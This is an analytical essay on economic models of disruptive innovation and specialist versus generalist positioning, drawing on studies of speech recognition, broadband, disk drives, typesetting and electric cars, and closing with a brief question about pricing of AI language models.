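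Suppose a successful technology would add $40 million to the incumbent's profits of $100 million. If the firms compete, the entrant captures only half of the $40 million, and the incumbent's existing profits fall to $70 million. Cooperation would therefore save the two firms $20 million + $30 million = $50 million. While integration costs $80 million, they have no reason to make a deal, so the entrant competes. Once integration costs $40 million, they do have a reason, and the entrant becomes a partner.

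Gans adds on the blog Digitopoly that an entrant has less to lose than an incumbent from testing an unproven technology, because a poor early version would disappoint the incumbent's existing customers.

Marx and colleagues looked for this pattern among 579 firms that entered speech recognition between 1952 and 2010, using some 15,000 pages of trade journals. They identified three potentially disruptive technologies: systems that needed no special hardware, systems that detected only key words, and systems that did not restrict users to a fixed set of phrases. At entry, the products of firms that adopted one of these early recognised about half as many words as other firms' products.

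Of the 118 early adopters, 12.7% competed first and cooperated later, compared with 7.8% of the other firms. The software company Vlingo, for example, sold a speech-recognition app to smartphone owners before licensing its technology to phone makers. Its co-founder Michael Phillips said the app had helped prove that the technology worked.

Among firms that began by competing, those adopting a disruptive technology were about four times as likely to switch to cooperation. For this estimate, Marx and colleagues counted a firm as disruptive only in the year of adoption, although under the theory it would spend some time proving the technology before cooperating. The result was similar when they let the effect fade over later years, and it also held when they stopped counting acquisitions as cooperation.

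The pattern is still uncommon, at about 15 of 118 firms (12.7%). Marx and colleagues caution that the association may not be causal. Firms choose their own strategies, and those planning to sell or license their technology later may differ from the rest in other ways.

If an incumbent can buy or license what the entrant has learned, waiting hurts it much less than in Chu and colleagues' model, where the entrant's head start is permanent. Whether it can depends on the industry. Speech-recognition firms held thousands of patents, which made it safer to show their technology to a potential partner. Disk-drive makers had weaker protection because rivals could take a drive apart and copy it. New makers could also enter cheaply by hiring contract manufacturers. Marx and colleagues suggest that these conditions, as well as the disruptive technology itself, may explain why disk-drive entrants competed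 with incumbents until they replaced them.

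## Tests of the demand assumptions in past markets

In most of these models, who wins depends on assumptions about customers. Adner's model assumes that willingness to pay flattens as products improve and that customers' preferences never change. A manager who wants to use the model as a warning would also need to measure how much two segments' preferences overlap before the entrant invades. Researchers have tested the flattening fairly directly. They have found both stable and changing preferences, and have made little attempt to measure overlap in advance.

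### What households would pay for faster internet

Broadband is a convenient test of flattening because speed has an agreed unit, megabits per second (Mbps). Researchers usually run a choice experiment, a form of conjoint analysis. People choose repeatedly between hypothetical services that differ in price and features, and researchers infer from the choices how much people would pay for each feature.

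*Willingness to pay for internet speed and quality* (2024) reports a survey of 5,200 people in four American states. They valued going from 1 to 25 Mbps at 2.32 times as much as going from 25 to 100 Mbps, although the second increase is about three times as large. This is diminishing marginal utility without saturation. Each doubling of speed was worth the same, since speed doubles 4.64 times between 1 and 25 Mbps and twice between 25 and 100, and 4.64 divided by 2 is 2.32. The match is so exact that it probably reflects the type of curve the researchers fitted to the answers. If so, the figure cannot show whether people with very fast connections have stopped caring about speed.

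Prince and his co-authors come closer to an answer with two national surveys in *Distinguishing Bandwidth and Latency in Households’ Willingness-to-Pay for Broadband Internet Speed*. The last column below shows their monthly values divided by the number of doublings.

| Increase in speed | Value per month | Value per Mbps | Value per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 10 Mbps | $14 | $2.34 | $11 |
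| 10 to 25 Mbps | $24 | $1.57 | $18 |
| 100 to 1,000 Mbps | $19 | $0.02 | $6 |

The value of an extra megabit falls at every step, but the value of doubling the speed first rises and then drops by two thirds. This looks more like Adner's demand S curve than the formula in the 2001 and 2002 models. With a threshold of 4 Mbps and an exponent of 0.25, the last increase in speed should be worth about four times as much as the first, but households valued it at only 1.4 times as much. Households still placed some value on speeds above 100 Mbps, but a firm offering 1,000 Mbps could charge a typical household only $19 a month more than a rival offering 100 Mbps.

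Households would also pay $8.66 a month to cut latency, the delay before data arrives, from satellite to wired levels. That is almost half of what they would pay for the tenfold increase in speed. Christensen would expect customers with enough speed to start comparing services on features like latency, but these averages don't show whether households with fast connections cared more about it than others did.

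People in choice experiments do not spend their own money, so the dollar amounts are less reliable than the general shape of the curve. *Willingness to pay for broadband*, based on a 2022 experiment in Wisconsin, also found that extra speed becomes less valuable as speed rises.

### What disk-drive sales can show

Igami's estimates for disk drives come from actual purchases. His data give the yearly average price and number of drives shipped for each combination of format and capacity class. The data separate the United States from other countries, and computer makers from distributors and end users, for a total of 405 observations. Igami used a logit model to relate each combination's market share to its price, format and capacity, with removable drives as the alternative.

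A simple comparison of prices and sales would be misleading, because popular drives can command higher prices. Buyers then seem not to mind paying more. Igami corrected for this with factors that should affect a drive's price but not buyers' tastes, such as its price in other regions and the number of competing models. The correction made a large difference:

| | Without correction | With correction |
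|---|---|---|
| Effect of a $1,000 price increase on utility | −0.93 | −3.28 |
| Value of doubling capacity | $30 | $254 |
| Value of the smaller format | $1,882 | $277 |

The dollar values follow from his coefficients. Without the correction, desktop buyers would seem to have cared enormously about small size and hardly at all about capacity. The second column is more plausible, but it depends on the correction being right.

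The corrected estimates also imply that if a 5.25-inch and a 3.5-inch drive sold equally well, a $100 price cut on one would raise its share of their combined sales from 50% to 58%, and a $300 cut would raise it to 73%. The formats were therefore substitutes, although far from perfect ones. Igami attributes at least 51% of incumbents' delay in adopting the new format to cannibalisation.

These estimates cannot test whether willingness to pay saturates, because they use the logarithm of capacity, which assumes that every doubling is worth the same to buyers. Igami also held the weights buyers place on price, format and capacity constant over the 18 years, letting only the unexplained popularity of each format change. And in a simple logit model, a price cut on a 40-megabyte drive reduces sales of every other drive by the same percentage, whether it holds 30 megabytes or 300. This is unlikely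 if some buyers need 300 megabytes. The best demand estimates for the most famous case of disruption therefore provide little evidence about thresholds or about overlap between segments.

Igami treats each year's purchases as separate decisions. That is reasonable for computer makers, who need drives every year, but households can wait for a better or cheaper product. *Dynamics of Consumer Demand for New Durable Goods* (Gowrisankaran and Rysman, 2009) allowed for waiting and repeat purchases in the market for digital camcorders. It found that sales respond to a temporary price change about 25% less over a year than over a month, presumably because some buyers only change when they buy. A researcher who ignored this could mistake a change in when people buy for a change in what they want.

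### Faster computers and heavier software

New software such as Windows 95 can raise customers' thresholds. This may happen whenever computers improve, because programmers write more demanding software when people own faster computers. If requirements always rise with performance, the oversupply Christensen describes may never occur, and the incumbent's lead may never lose its value.

Christensen and Michael Raynor argued in 2003 that computer processors had become faster than mainstream customers could use, whereas typists in the early 1980s sometimes had to wait for an Intel 286 chip to catch up. King and Baatartogtokh asked experts about such claims in 77 cases from Christensen's books. In 60 of them, according to their article in MIT Sloan Management Review, the experts did not think incumbents had exceeded customers' needs or were likely to. The experts thought oversupply was uncommon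 even in computing. Apple's first Macintosh, for example, used a powerful processor to run a graphical interface that made computers easier for beginners to use. As local networks became faster, customers found ways to use the extra capacity.

This result is serious because Christensen and Raynor had chosen the cases to illustrate their theory. The 82 experts also knew the industries well. According to *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later article about the survey, more than half were academics, and the rest had written books about the industries, analysed them for investors or worked in them. But asking for a yes or no on whether a product exceeds customers' needs is crude, and Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) criticises the survey for reading the theory very literally.

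Rising requirements could delay disruption considerably. In the earlier example with two curves, where the firms started at 100 and 60 and both gained 15 a year, the entrant met mainstream requirements after four years. Now suppose that new software always needs 90% of the performance of the incumbent's latest machine. The entrant meets the requirement when

60 + 15*t* = 0.9 × (100 + 15*t*), so *t* = 20 years.

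If new software needs everything the incumbent's machine can do, the entrant never meets the requirement.

A defender of the demand-side models can reply that heavier software doesn't raise everyone's requirements equally. A shopkeeper who only keeps accounts doesn't need film-editing software, and can buy the cheaper machine while film editors stay with the incumbent. Adner's model also requires only that an entrant's product be acceptable and cheap enough, so it can apply without oversupply. According to King and Baatartogtokh's experts, for instance, film studios replaced hand animation because it cost too much, not because it was better than audiences wanted. Their account counts against Christensen's explanation but not against Adner's.

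The reply works better for Adner than for Christensen, but it is too easy to make if the only evidence of a customer's requirements is whether the customer left. A proper test needs a separate measure of those requirements. Researchers could compare the minimum specifications that publishers print on their software with the performance of the cheapest new computers in the same year. If the cheapest machines kept falling short of what popular programs required, the objection would hold for those users. Neither King and Baatartogtokh's survey nor the other studies of disruption discussed here make this comparison.

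Broadband customers had little use for more speed at one point in time, yet their requirements rose over the years. *Household Demand For Broadband Internet Service*, by Rosston, Savage and Waldman, reports a survey of more than 6,200 people in late 2009 and early 2010. Households would pay $45 a month to go from a slow connection to a fast one, but only $3 more for a very fast one. The paper's explanation is that most households used the internet for things like email and light browsing, which did not need very high speeds. Yet a typical household would pay about $79 a month for fast, reliable service, up from $46 in 2003, partly because people had found new uses for it. Broadband prices had hardly changed, so most of the gain went to customers. Survey evidence that customers have enough performance therefore applies only to the uses they have at the time.

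### Changing preferences and changing products

New uses can also change which features matter most. In *Customer preference discontinuities*, Tripsas (2008) traced this in the history of typesetting machines, which printers and publishers used to prepare text for printing. In her model, customers' preferences change gradually for long periods and then suddenly, and the sudden changes can push a mature industry into a new technology. Tripsas concluded that a sudden change in preferences drove each of the three transitions she studied, first to analog phototypesetters, then to phototypesetters that used cathode-ray tubes, and later to laser imagesetters.

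The spread of offset printing shows how this can happen. Offset printing works from a photographic image of the page, and producing one from metal type took costly extra steps. Printers who switched to offset therefore had a new reason to want a machine that set type photographically. Adner's model can't represent this change because its weights are fixed.

Some preferences lasted, however. Danneels cites an earlier study in which Tripsas found that the manufacturer Mergenthaler Linotype remained an industry leader for over a century, through three changes of technology. It owned the rights to its fonts, which kept their value whichever machine produced them.

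Evidence on electric cars points towards stable preferences. *Technology advancement is driving electric vehicle adoption* (2023) examined whether Americans were buying more electric cars because their tastes had changed or because the cars had improved. The researchers showed car buyers 15 sets of three vehicles, asked which they would choose, and compared the answers with those from a similar survey in 2012 and 2013, according to Newswise's *Technology advances fuel EV popularity*. Improved technology had the larger effect. Jeremy Michalek, one of the researchers, went further in Inside Climate News' *It's the Features, Stupid*, saying "Consumers haven't changed." Electric cars' share of new sales had more than doubled in two years, to 7.2%, which could easily have been mistaken for a change in tastes by someone who saw only the sales figures.

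The electric car study is better evidence on whether preferences stay fixed than the history of typesetting, because its surveys covered the same features at two different times. When customers buy a machine with a new ability, a historian cannot easily tell whether they had wanted it all along. But the car surveys span only about a decade, and most people used cars for much the same purposes throughout, whereas printers were businesses whose own methods changed. Three or four markets are too few to establish a pattern, but fixed preferences may be a reasonable assumption for consumers with a settled use for a product, and a riskier one when the customer is a firm in a changing industry, as computer makers were when they bought disk drives.

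### Price and inferior technologies in seven markets

Evidence from a single market cannot show how often technologies that start out inferior win. In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) therefore studied every technology ever sold in seven markets, from lighting and computer printers to painkillers. They followed 36 technologies, each using a different scientific principle, for an average of about 50 years. Because their sample included failures, it avoided a common criticism of Christensen's cases.

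They distinguish three events. In technology disruption, the new technology overtakes the old one on the main measure of performance. In firm disruption, a firm using the new technology gains a larger market share than the leading firm using the old one. In demand disruption, products using the new technology outsell those using the old one. Demand disruption is the closest of the three to disruption in the narrow sense, but it counts as such only if the new technology is still worse on the main measure when it takes the lead in sales.

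Sood and Tellis estimated a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that disruption happens in a given year if it has not happened already. In simplified form,

ln(hazard) = effect of time + *b*1 × (cheaper at entry) + *b*2 × (worse at entry) + other effects.

Each term in brackets is 1 if the description fits the new technology and 0 otherwise. Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient of 0.7 would roughly double the hazard. The other effects include whether an outsider introduced the technology, whether that firm was small, and how much performance had improved in the past year.

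In Sood and Tellis's data, a lower price at entry increased the hazard of both technology and firm disruption, which supports Adner's emphasis on price. But few technologies were cheaper than the leader at entry, including only two of the 17 that started with worse performance. This contradicts Christensen's description of disruptive products as typically cheaper. It is less of a problem for Adner's model, in which an entrant can start by selling to niche customers at a high price and become cheap enough for the mainstream years later. Because Sood and Tellis recorded relative prices only at entry, they could not test whether later price cuts led customers to switch.

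They also report that entering with worse performance reduced the hazard of firm disruption. This result looks fragile. Their percentages imply that 5 of the 17 technologies that started out worse led to firm disruption, compared with 3 of the 19 that started out better, so the unadjusted rate was higher for those that started out worse. The reported result therefore depends on statistical adjustments for several other factors, made with only eight disruptions in the whole sample.

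The timing of the disruptions is a bigger problem for the demand-side models. On average, firm disruption came about ten years after technology disruption, and every technology that caused firm disruption also overtook the old one in performance at some point. So in a typical case, the leading firm probably lost its position to a technology that was already better, which is ordinary progress. New technologies nearly always brought a new feature, such as the compactness of flat LCD monitors, but firms kept competing for mainstream customers on the original measure of performance.

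However, Sood and Tellis treat all magnetic storage as one technology, so their study could not count Christensen's best-known case, the 3.5-inch drive's displacement of the 5.25-inch drive, as a disruption. Their sample also includes a clear example of customers disregarding better performance. Incandescent bulbs dominated sales for decades after other kinds of lighting had overtaken them in performance.

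Sood and Tellis did not model demand disruption separately, because in their sample it usually happened together with firm disruption or soon after. They therefore do not estimate how price affects when most customers switch, which is what Adner's model is meant to explain.

### Measuring overlap before the event

Choice experiments could in principle supply the weights in Adner's formula. In his model, a segment's two weights have the same ratio as the amounts its customers would pay for small, equal percentage improvements in the two features. Suppose desktop makers would pay $30 for 10% more capacity and $10 for a drive that is 10% more compact, while portable makers would pay $20 for each. The desktop makers' weight on capacity is then about 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75, and the portable makers' is 0.5. The overlap is 0.75 and the symmetry value is 0.25, so the desktop makers are the more one-sided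 group and more exposed to invasion.

Researchers can also identify segments while a market is young. In *Electric and Plug-In Hybrid Vehicle Demand*, Sheldon, DeShazo and Carson used a choice experiment and a latent class model, which groups people by the pattern of their choices. They found that plug-in hybrids attracted different customers from fully electric cars. Hybrids' extra cost also exceeded what people would pay by about the size of existing subsidies, while the gap for fully electric cars was roughly ten times as large. This is most of the information that Adner's model needs, but Sheldon and colleagues were studying subsidies, not trying to predict an invasion. There seems to be no published case of researchers measuring two segments' overlap while a technology was still in its niche and later checking whether the model had predicted the outcome.

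People may not know what they will want from a product they have hardly used. In Rosston, Savage and Waldman's survey, people who had been online for less than a year and had slow connections would pay $31 a month for basic broadband and nothing extra for a very fast connection. A typical household would pay $59 for basic broadband. If experience caused the difference, a survey of newcomers would have badly underestimated later demand. But keener households may have subscribed earlier, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

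Danneels points out that forecasting requires estimating both the performance customers will demand and the performance engineers will deliver. Extending past trends is difficult for a young technology because it has little history. He suggests borrowing methods from technology forecasting, such as the Delphi technique, which combines the estimates of several experts.

Two of Christensen's own predictions of disruption failed. He and Joseph Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch disk drives were ignoring the new 1.8-inch format and risked being displaced by firms that sold it. When Gary Marks of Conner Peripherals disagreed, they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. Marks was right, and by 2015 manufacturers had stopped making 1.8-inch drives, according to King and Baatartogtokh. In 2003, Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other radiation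 imaging, but radiation imaging improved and ultrasound remained a specialised tool. In both cases, a smaller or simpler product had an established rival and customers who liked it, but those facts were not enough to predict that it would displace the rival.

Sood and Tellis had more success without measuring overlap. They left out one technology at a time, fitted their model to the other 35, and predicted whether and when the one left out would cause disruption. With yearly updates, the average error was 0.6 years for firm disruption and 6.1 years for technology disruption. But they used the same technologies to choose the cut-off for predicting a disruption, balancing false alarms against missed cases, so the model may do worse on new ones.

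## When one product for everyone beats specialised products

A firm that could sell to two segments has to decide whether to design its product for one of them or offer the same product to both. The best-known advice came in 1980 from Michael Porter of Harvard Business School, who argued that a firm should be either a cost leader, which sells cheaply to price-conscious customers, or a differentiator, which charges demanding customers more for higher quality. He warned that a firm that tried to do both would be "stuck in the middle" and lose each group to a rival that specialised in it. Many firms, including Toyota and McDonald's, have nevertheless done very well by combining the two strategies.

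Adner, Ruiz-Aliseda and Zemsky (2016), in *Specialist versus Generalist Positioning*, worked out when Porter's advice holds. Their model has two market segments. A specialist designs its product for one segment, and a generalist sells one product to both. Who wins depends on how much the segments differ in what they will pay for quality, and on how far firms can raise quality through fixed investment instead of a higher cost for every unit. Both segments agree on which product is better, unlike the segments in Adner's 2002 model, which wanted different features.

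### Two ways to pay for quality

A customer's willingness to pay for a product of quality *d* is

*a* × √*d*,

where *a* is the customer's taste for quality. It is *a*L in the low-end segment and *a*H in the high-end segment, and the ratio *h* = *a*H/*a*L measures demand heterogeneity. The square root gives everyone diminishing marginal utility, since quality has to quadruple before a customer will pay twice as much.

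Firms can choose between two technologies. With the first, all the cost of quality falls on each unit, and a product of quality *d* costs *d* to make. With the second, part of the cost is a fixed investment:

cost per unit = (1 − *f*) × *d*

fixed cost = *f* × *K* × *d*.

The number *f*, between 0 and 1, is the technology's scalability. In *Stuck in the Middle With You*, from the Tuck School of Business, Adner contrasts two ways to improve a Lexus. Leather trim has low scalability because every car needs new leather. A hybrid motor has high scalability because developing it costs the same whether the company sells three cars or three million. Many improvements fall in between, such as self-driving technology, which needs research and software but also sensors in every car.

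Raising quality by one unit costs 1 per customer with the first technology, or *K* in total if the firm pays for it entirely with fixed investment. The two cost the same when the firm has *K* customers. Each segment has *m* customers, and Adner and colleagues assume that *K* lies between *m* and 2*m*, so fixed investment is too expensive for a firm that serves one segment but worthwhile for a firm that serves both.

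Up to three firms decide whether to enter, which technology to use and what quality to offer. They then compete on price in each segment separately. A firm losing a segment will cut its price as far as its cost per unit, so the winner must offer customers at least as good a deal. The winner's margin on each customer is the value it creates (willingness to pay minus cost per unit) minus the value its best rival would create.

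### Why specialists win when all costs are per unit

In one of the paper's examples, the tastes are 1 and 1.9, *K* is 1.4 and *m* is 1. The results are easier to read if one unit of money is $100 and each segment has a million customers.

A specialist using the first technology creates *a*√*d* − *d* for each customer. This is greatest when one more unit of quality adds as much to willingness to pay as it adds to cost, which happens at

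*d* = *a*²/4.

The cost leader therefore chooses a quality of 0.25, and the differentiator chooses 0.90. A generalist using the same technology does best at a compromise of 0.53.

| Product | Quality | Cost per unit | Value to a low-end customer, minus cost | Value to a high-end customer, minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost leader's | 0.25 | $25 | $25 | $70 |
| Generalist's | 0.53 | $53 | $20 | $85 |
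| Differentiator's | 0.90 | $90 | $5 | $90 |

The generalist creates $5 less than the specialist in each segment, so it cannot win either of them. No other compromise would help, because

*a*√*d* − *d* = *a*²/4 − (√*d* − *a*/2)²,

and the last term is a loss unless the product has exactly the quality that suits the segment. Porter's claim is therefore correct whenever firms can only raise quality by spending more on each unit.

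The specialists limit each other's prices even though each has its own segment. A low-end customer could get almost $5 of value from the differentiator's product if the differentiator sold it at cost, so the cost leader can charge only $45.25 for a product worth $50 to that customer. The differentiator charges $110.50 for a product worth $180.50 to its own customers. Each firm earns about $20 million.

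### How fixed investment helps the generalist

A generalist using the second technology spreads its fixed cost over 2*m* customers. Its best quality is

*d*G = ¼ × ((*a*L + *a*H)/2)² × 1/(1 − *f* + *fK*/(2*m*))².

The first squared term is the average taste of the two segments. The expression 1 − *f* + *fK*/(2*m*) is the average cost of providing one customer with one unit of quality. This cost falls from 1 when *f* is 0 to 0.85 when *f* is 0.5, so the generalist raises its quality from 0.53 to 0.73.

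At *f* = 0.5, the generalist pays a fixed cost of $51 million plus $36 per unit. Low-end customers would pay $85 for its product and high-end customers $162. Even if both specialists are in the market and willing to sell at cost, the generalist can earn a margin of $24 on each low-end customer and $35 on each high-end customer. That comes to $59 million, or $8 million after the fixed cost, so the specialists cannot stay in business against it.

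In general, the generalist can break into a market held by specialists if it creates more total value, after its fixed cost, than they do together. The two totals are

generalist: *m*(*a*L + *a*H)² / (4 × (2 − *f*(2 − *K*/*m*)))

specialists: *m*(*a*L² + *a*H²) / 4.

Setting them equal and solving for *f* gives the threshold

*f* = (*h* − 1)² / [(*h*² + 1)(2 − *K*/*m*)].

In the example, the threshold level of scalability is 0.81/(4.61 × 0.6), or about 0.29. Specialists can hold the market only below that level. The threshold rises with *h*, because a compromise suits both segments less well as their tastes diverge. It reaches 1 when *h* is about 4.8. Above that ratio, specialists can keep the market even if the generalist pays for quality entirely with fixed investment.

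The generalist at *f* = 0.5 wins the high-end segment with a product that is worse than the differentiator's. If the differentiator was the incumbent, this is disruption in the narrow sense, and it happens because the generalist's cost per unit is so much lower. With greater scalability the generalist's product becomes the better one, and its victory is ordinary progress. The change comes at

*f* = (1 − 1/*h*) / (2 − *K*/*m*),

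which is about 0.79 in the example. At *f* = 1 the generalist chooses a quality of 1.07, above both specialists. Adner and colleagues give the example of Barnes & Noble, whose book superstores had a wider selection than the independent shops that used to serve the most demanding readers. A generalist never offers lower quality than the cost leader, since its customers value quality more on average and it pays less to provide it.

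A new technology can look more scalable than it is. Around 2013, many commentators expected free online courses to transform universities, because one recorded lecture can reach any number of students. But good courses also needed moderators and teaching assistants, so *f* was lower and *K* was higher than early advocates had supposed. Students also want different things from their education, and a single massive course serves few of them well.

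### Markets that can go either way

Entering a market is harder for the generalist than defending one. Suppose *f* is 0.2 in the example. Against both specialists, the generalist could earn margins of $4.50 and $8.70, for a total of about $13 million. That is less than its fixed cost of nearly $17 million, so it stays out.

If the generalist enters first, it cannot recover the $17 million it has already spent, so it will cut its prices to as low as its cost per unit to keep its customers. At those prices it beats either specialist, so neither can enter profitably. Both arrangements are equilibria, meaning no firm can gain by changing only its own plans. Which one emerges depends on who entered first or on what the firms expect of each other.

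The thresholds that Adner and colleagues derive give the following ranges when *K* is 1.4 and *m* is 1.

| Ratio of tastes (*h*) | Only specialists | Either | Only a generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | *f* below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.13 | above 0.13 |
| 1.9 | *f* below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.29 | above 0.29 |
| 2.5 | *f* below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.52 | above 0.52 |
| 3 | *f* below 0.37 | 0.37 to 0.67 | above 0.67 |
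| 4 | *f* below 0.73 | 0.73 to 0.88 | above 0.88 |
| 5 | *f* below 0.93 | above 0.93 | never |
| 6 | always | never | never |

For the first three ratios, the boundary between the first two ranges is the point at which a cost leader could no longer take the low-end segment from an established generalist. For the higher ratios, it is the point below which the generalist would rather abandon the low end and become a differentiator, because high-end customers pay so much more than the rest.

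Accounting rules can also weaken a generalist. At *f* = 0.5, sharing the fixed cost evenly among two million customers adds about $25 to the cost of each unit, raising it to $62. By this measure, the generalist creates only $23 for each low-end customer, while the cost leader creates $25, so the low end appears to be a losing business. If managers refused to sell below $62, a cost leader could enter and take the low end. The generalist would then have only $35 million from the high end to cover a fixed cost of $51 million. A generalist that prices this way is safe from specialists only when *f* is at least 0.675.

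### Profits, welfare and the size of the segments

In the example, the generalist raises profits but leaves customers worse off. The two specialists create $115 million of value, and customers keep $75 million of it because the specialists compete. At *f* = 0.5 the generalist creates $124 million, but as the only seller it captures all of that by charging each customer the most they would pay. The low-end price rises from $45 to $85. The high-end price rises from $110.50 to $162, even though high-end customers get a worse product than the specialist offered.

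When either a generalist or specialists could win the market, total value is smaller if the generalist wins. At *f* = 0.2, the generalist would create $112 million in value, less than the specialists would, but industry profits would be far higher because competition would have disappeared. Someone who looked only at profits would wrongly conclude that the generalist had made the industry more efficient.

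A widening gap in tastes can therefore reduce an industry's profits. In one of the paper's runs, with *K* at 1.6 and *f* at 0.3, a generalist holds the whole market until the high-end taste reaches 1.67 times the low-end taste. The specialists can then hold the market, and if they replace the generalist at that point, industry profits drop by about three quarters.

The cost leader's profit can also fall when its customers value its product more. If the low-end taste rises from 1 to 1.2 while both specialists stay in the market, the cost leader's profit falls from $20 million to $12 million, because low-end customers also value the differentiator's product more, making it a closer substitute. This effect disappears when *h* is above 2, because the differentiator's product then costs more to make than low-end customers would pay for it.

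Segments of unequal size change the threshold to

*f* = (*h* − 1)² / [(1/*m*H + *h*²/*m*L)(*m*H + *m*L − *K*)],

where *m*H and *m*L are the numbers of high-end and low-end customers. With two million customers in total and the same tastes as before, the threshold is 0.29 for equal segments. If 1.3 million customers are in the high end, it falls to 0.23, because more of the market will pay for the generalist's investment in quality. Specialists are safest when low-end customers outnumber high-end customers by exactly the ratio *h*. That means about 1.31 million against 0.69 million here, with a threshold of 0.32. When the high end is smaller than that, adding customers to it helps specialists, because it makes the market more mixed.

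### Diminishing utility does not decide the outcome

In this model, a product made for everyone often beats specialised products, even though all customers have diminishing marginal utility in every case. A customer who gains little from extra quality has little reason to choose an elaborate product made for everyone, but this is not enough to ensure that specialists win.

Returns to quality that diminish faster can even help the generalist. The square root raises quality to the power 0.5. Using other powers, with the tastes still at 1 and 1.9 and *K* at 1.4, changes the threshold as follows.

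| Power | Differentiator's quality as a multiple of the cost leader's | Generalist breaks in when *f* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0.48 |

With a power of 0.25, extra quality loses its value quickly for both segments, so even the differentiator stops adding quality early. This makes the two specialists' products more alike, and one product in between suits both segments fairly well. With a power of 0.75, the high-end segment wants 13 times as much quality as the low-end segment, so a product in between suits both poorly.

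Saturation in one segment is more dangerous for the generalist. Suppose low-end customers are like the shopkeeper and will pay $50 for any product with a quality of at least 0.25, but never more. They would buy the generalist's better product at that price, but would pay nothing extra for its higher quality. Even at *f* = 1, the generalist would then create only $114.5 million, just less than the specialists' $115.25 million, so the specialists could hold the market at any level of scalability. This result is sensitive to the cost of the investment. If *K* were 1.2 instead of 1.4, the generalist would create $125 million at *f* = 1 and enter the market.

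Whether saturation protects specialists depends on which customers are saturated and how much the fixed investment costs. Knowing that some customers have stopped paying for improvements is therefore not enough to predict that they will choose a specialised product.

### Evidence on Porter's claim

Researchers have tested Porter's claim mostly by comparing the profits of firms in different positions. *Strategic purity* (Thornhill and White, 2007) found that, among 2,351 businesses, those closer to a single strategy performed better. *Why pure strategies may be wrong for transition economy firms* (Shinkle, Kriauciunas and Hundley, 2013) found that this benefit was smaller in countries with less market-oriented institutions.

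In *The best strategy is to be good at whatever it is you do*, the economist Kay reports a different result. He compared firms' returns on capital with how the market perceived them, and found that firms combining low cost with high quality earned the most. Firms with low cost and low quality, high cost and high quality, or a medium level of both earned returns similar to one another. Kay also recalls that Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, prospered for years with the slogan "Good food costs less at Sainsbury's", although by 2015 the discounters Aldi and Lidl and the upmarket Waitrose were doing better than the chains in between.

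Mixed results fit the 2016 model, which predicts that the middle is a good position in some industries and a bad one in others, but they would also fit almost any theory that allows exceptions. Levinthal (2016), in *Special Issue on Competitive Positioning*, credits the model with adding economies of scale to a debate that had neglected them. A proper test would therefore compare industries in which quality comes from fixed costs with industries in which it comes from costs per unit.

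*Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) compares restaurants and daily newspapers in American cities. A better meal usually needs more expensive ingredients and more labour for each customer, while a better newspaper needs more or better reporters, whose salaries do not depend on how many copies it sells. In larger cities, restaurants covered a wider range of quality, and each kept a small share of the market. Newspapers in larger cities were better on average, but the newspaper market remained concentrated.

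The reasoning behind the comparison is older than the 2016 model. Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, showed that when firms compete on quality and price, the number that can survive may be limited. If higher quality hardly raises the cost per unit, the best firm can afford to undercut the others. A French restaurant cannot do this to McDonald's because, as Berry and Waldfogel point out, some people would still prefer a hamburger even if the restaurant sold its meals at marginal cost. *Information Goods vs. Industrial Goods* similarly concludes that the leading firm in a market for products like software behaves almost like a monopolist, even if anyone can enter and customers gain nothing from using the same product as other people.

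The newspaper comparison is only indirect evidence for the role of fixed costs, because it compares markets of different sizes rather than following a generalist as it displaces specialists. Restaurants and newspapers also differ in other ways. For example, people tend to want more variety in where they eat than in which newspaper they read.

### Prices, product lines and what counts as quality

Adner and colleagues let every firm charge the two segments different prices for the same product. If a lone firm had to set a single price, at *f* = 0.5 it would earn at most $59 million by serving both segments, because the price could not exceed what low-end customers would pay. It would earn $90 million by making the differentiator's product and selling it only to the high end. Even at *f* = 1, it would earn only $71 million by serving both segments. The firm would therefore abandon the low end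 and leave it open to a cost leader. Adner and colleagues note that competition with a single price is considerably more complicated to analyse, so it remains unclear how often a generalist would win under that rule.

Each firm in the model makes only one product, but a firm can sometimes avoid the problem by also selling a cheaper version with fewer features. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* considers a monopolist whose cost per unit is the same for every version. Adding a lower-quality version is profitable if the monopolist would choose to serve a larger share of the market when selling only that version than when selling only the high-quality one. A firm with several products could also share its fixed investment across them while adapting the rest to each segment, as a car maker does when it puts the same engine in a basic car and a luxury one. It would then have the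 generalist's economies of scale with less compromise, making the choice between general and specialised products less clear-cut than in the model.

The most restrictive assumption may be that the segments agree on what quality is. Fixed investment makes a generalist's product better for everyone only if everyone wants the same improvements. In late 2001, 18 daily newspapers served the New York metropolitan area, but only three were major city papers. Nearly all the others covered a particular county, and one advertised itself as "Ocean County's only daily newspaper". Readers in Ocean County would still need another paper for local news, however many reporters the *New York Times* hired.

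Mobile apps raise the same difficulty, because they differ in what they do as well as in how well they do it. In *Positioning in Digital Markets*, Zhao-Ding and Gaba (2026) studied photo and video apps that entered Apple's American app store between 2014 and 2018. They used app descriptions to identify each app's core function, such as photo editing, and its additional functions. When customers were generally dissatisfied with existing apps, new apps focused more on their core function. When customers disagreed more in their ratings, new apps focused less on their core function and copied more of their additional functions from successful rivals.

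The second finding conflicts with the 2016 model, in which greater differences among customers favour specialists. Zhao-Ding and Gaba attribute it to uncertainty. Developers who see divided opinions know that customers want different things, but not which combination will sell, so they make a versatile app and imitate what has already worked. Firms in the 2016 model, by contrast, know exactly what each segment will pay. The app study also measures what developers chose to offer, not whether it succeeded, so specialised apps might still have done better in those markets. But the study suggests that a market with varied customers can fill up with general products for a while because nobody yet knows what the specialised ones should be.

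## Whether buyers keep paying for more AI capability

Several companies now sell language models, AI systems that read and write text, at very different prices. If buyers are like the shopkeeper, they will settle for a cheap model once it is good enough, and the maker of the best model won't be able to charge much more for it. But if they are like the architect, a company that stays far enough ahead can keep its customers at a high price.

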